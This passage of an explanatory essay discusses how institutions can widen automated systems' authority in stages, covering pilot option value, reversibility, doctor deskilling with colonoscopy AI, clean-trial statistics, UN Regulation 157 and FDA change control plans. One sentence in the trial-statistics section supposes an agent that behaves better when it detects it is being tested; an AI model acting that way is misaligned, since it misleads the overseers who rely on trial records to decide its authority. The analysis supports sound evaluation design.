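The better forecast adds $10,000 to the value of deploying now but $45,000 to the value of the pilot. Faster progress can therefore be a reason to delay full deployment. The result depends on how easily the company can upgrade. With the first forecast, deploying now becomes the best choice if upgrades can give the installed system more than 45% of the improvement.

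After Tewari's pilot, the company doesn't have to keep using anything from it, but this is harder to arrange in practice. The insurer in the earlier example might never replace its limited system. If it kept that system permanently, the system would have to earn more than $20 million in the good case to beat immediate automation, assuming it did no harm in the bad case. An insurer can reduce this risk by setting the decision date before the trial begins and by requiring the supplier to make its data easy to move.

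### What can be reversed

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because nobody can get time back. Irreversibility needs a narrower meaning to be useful. It can mean a loss of flexibility, which option value measures, or the loss of something that money or a substitute can't replace, such as a species.

"Reversible" is also ambiguous when institutions automate decisions. It can mean that a single decision can be undone, that the system can be withdrawn, or that the institution can still work without it.

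| Use | Single decision | Deployment | Ability to do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring loan applicants | The bank can reconsider a refusal, but the applicant may have lost the house | The bank can return to its old scorecard | The bank needs staff who can still assess an applicant |
| Scoring defendants for bail | Nobody can give back a night in jail | The court can stop using the score | Judges still decide cases, so they keep the skill |
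| Helping doctors find polyps | The doctor may find a missed polyp next time, or it may become a fatal cancer | The hospital can switch the software off | Doctors may have become worse at finding polyps unaided |

An institution can easily confuse being able to withdraw a system with being able to undo its decisions. A court may call its risk score a reversible experiment because it can cancel the contract, but cancelling doesn't help a defendant who has already lost a job while in jail. A company may let people appeal every decision and still be unable to abandon the system, because nobody there remembers how to do the work without it. Robodebt's refunds show that even a decision about money may take years to reverse.

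Reversibility is also a matter of degree. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* distinguishes effects that fade when people stop causing them from effects that people have to work to undo. A wrong credit limit does little further harm after the bank corrects it, whereas a false fraud record may stay in other companies' files until someone removes it.

The insurer's $30 million threshold applies to all of this. If a bad system would cause deaths by refusing to pay for treatment, the insurer can't bring the cost below the threshold just by making the software easy to uninstall.

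### Losing the skill to work without the machine

Some of the best recent evidence on lost skills comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. Sánchez reports a Polish study of how often doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, when they worked without the software. The rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI came into routine use. The researchers compared two periods without a control group, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain part of the fall.

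A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
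|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last periods in either group. The less experienced doctors did better while the software was on but showed no clear benefit afterwards.

The trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss of skill, since the results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. Most doctors did only 100 to 300 examinations with the software, and three of the less experienced ones did 25 or fewer after losing it. Also, one study counted adenomas, while the other counted polyps by size. Together, the studies suggest that some months of AI use doesn't necessarily damage a doctor's skill, but they don't show what happens after several years.

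An institution can also lose a skill without anyone getting worse at it. If a bank loses 15% of its loan officers each year and hires no replacements because software does the work, 44% will remain after five years. New doctors who have always worked with AI may never learn to work without it, and neither colonoscopy study could test this.

Losing a skill matters only if the institution may need it again. Few banks need staff who can calculate interest by hand, but a hospital needs doctors who can find polyps when the software fails. Doctors who can't find polyps unaided are also less able to notice what the software misses.

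Sánchez recommends measuring doctors' performance both with and without AI. A hospital could do this by switching the software off for a random sample of examinations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, it would need roughly 820 unaided examinations from before the software was introduced and another 820 from after. A bank could have staff assess some applications without seeing the score, which would keep them in practice and give the bank independent assessments to compare with the score.

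### How many clean trials are enough

An institution that starts with a limited system needs a rule for when to give it more authority. A common approach is to wait until the system has worked many times without a serious failure. Statistics can show how much such a record proves.

If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

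(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A company that can tolerate one grave error in 10,000 decisions needs about 30,000 trials without one to support the claim that an agent meets that limit. An agent that handles 200 invoices a day would take 150 working days to complete them. If it makes one grave error, the company needs about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim.

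The company should collect this evidence while errors still do little harm. A system that fails once in 1,000 trials would make about 30 grave errors in 30,000. If the agent only proposes payments and a clerk decides independently, the company can compare their decisions and lose nothing when the agent is wrong. It can then let the agent pay small invoices alone, where the company can recover most mistaken payments, before raising the limit.

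The rule applies only while conditions stay the same. Thirty thousand clean payments under $500 are weak evidence about payments of $50,000, which attract more determined fraudsters. An update to the underlying model can change how the agent behaves, so the company may have to restart the count. The agent must also be unable to tell that it is in a trial, or it could behave better than it would afterwards. The company also has to notice failures. If its reviewers catch only half of the grave errors, the bound doubles, and the company needs 60,000 trials to bring it back down.

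Counting failures isn't a practical way to assess the risk of very rare disasters. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million kilometres. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car is no worse, its maker would need 300 million kilometres of driving without a fatal crash. A hundred cars driving day and night at 60 km/h would take almost six years to cover that distance. Regulators therefore have to rely on other evidence too, such as engineering analysis, tests of dangerous situations and reports of near misses.

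### Raising the speed limit for automated cars

Governments have widened the authority of automated cars in stages. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed without further input from the driver. It took effect on 22 January 2021, and the United Nations (2020) treaty record lists 57 parties.

The original version of *UN Regulation No. 157* limited these systems to 60 km/h, which in practice meant heavy motorway traffic. They could operate only on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of travel. The revised text (United Nations, 2023) describes the 60 km/h limit as a first step. Since 4 January 2023, the regulation has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h.

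To qualify for the higher speed, a manufacturer needs more than evidence that its cars were safe at 60 km/h. Above that speed, the system must be able to change lanes during a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which it performs if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over or if something serious fails. A car stopped in a traffic jam is in less danger than one stopped in the fast lane of a moving motorway, so the faster car needs a way to reach the hard shoulder. The manufacturer must also base its declared top speed on how far ahead the sensors can detect.

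Raising the permitted speed in stages is sensible because the higher speed creates a different problem. Braking at 5 m/s², a car needs about 28 metres to stop from 60 km/h but 130 metres from 130 km/h. A perfect record at the lower speed can't show that the sensors will detect an obstacle early enough at the higher one. Up to 60 km/h, the regulation requires the system to avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view under specified conditions, but above that speed it requires only strategies that reduce the potential for a collision.

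It is less clear how much real-world experience influenced the decision. The Robot Report says the change built on what countries had learned since adopting the regulation in June 2020. But GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) shows that Germany had already proposed 130 km/h in September 2020, four months before the first version took effect. Experience therefore can't have prompted the proposal, though it may have shaped the details.

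In June 2026, the same UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully driverless systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), such a system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers need an audited safety management system and must keep monitoring and reporting how their vehicles perform on the road. According to a drafting record on GlobalAutoRegs, the rules rely more on this monitoring and the manufacturer's documented argument for safety than on strict tests with pass marks. This approach suits dangers too rare to appear in a test, but regulators must be able to judge the manufacturer's argument and act quickly on its reports.

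### Approving changes to medical software in advance

The first AI medical devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration typically had "locked" algorithms, which give the same output for the same input and don't learn from use. Locking makes a device predictable, but if every significant improvement needs a new application, the manufacturer may leave a known weakness in place for months.

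The FDA now accepts a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies. The agency issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024, and Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) notes that they may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve. The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan contain:

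- the changes the manufacturer intends to make
- the methods it will use to develop, test and introduce them
- an assessment of their effects

If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again each time. For example, the maker of a polyp detector might plan to retrain it every six months on new images. The maker would release the new version only if, on a fixed set of test videos, it found at least as many polyps as the old one without raising more false alarms. The plan wouldn't cover a version that also told doctors which polyps were cancerous.

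An approved plan works like a delegation set. The manufacturer wants to sell the new version, so the tests must be strict enough to stop it from releasing a worse one. The manufacturer should not be free to choose new test videos after seeing the results.

Even if the retrained detector makes no serious errors on 300 test videos, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%. The old version's record of 30,000 clean examinations may not carry over, because retraining can create new errors. A manufacturer could release the update to a few hospitals first and keep the old version ready to restore. Those hospitals would gather evidence on the new version while any mistakes could affect only their patients.
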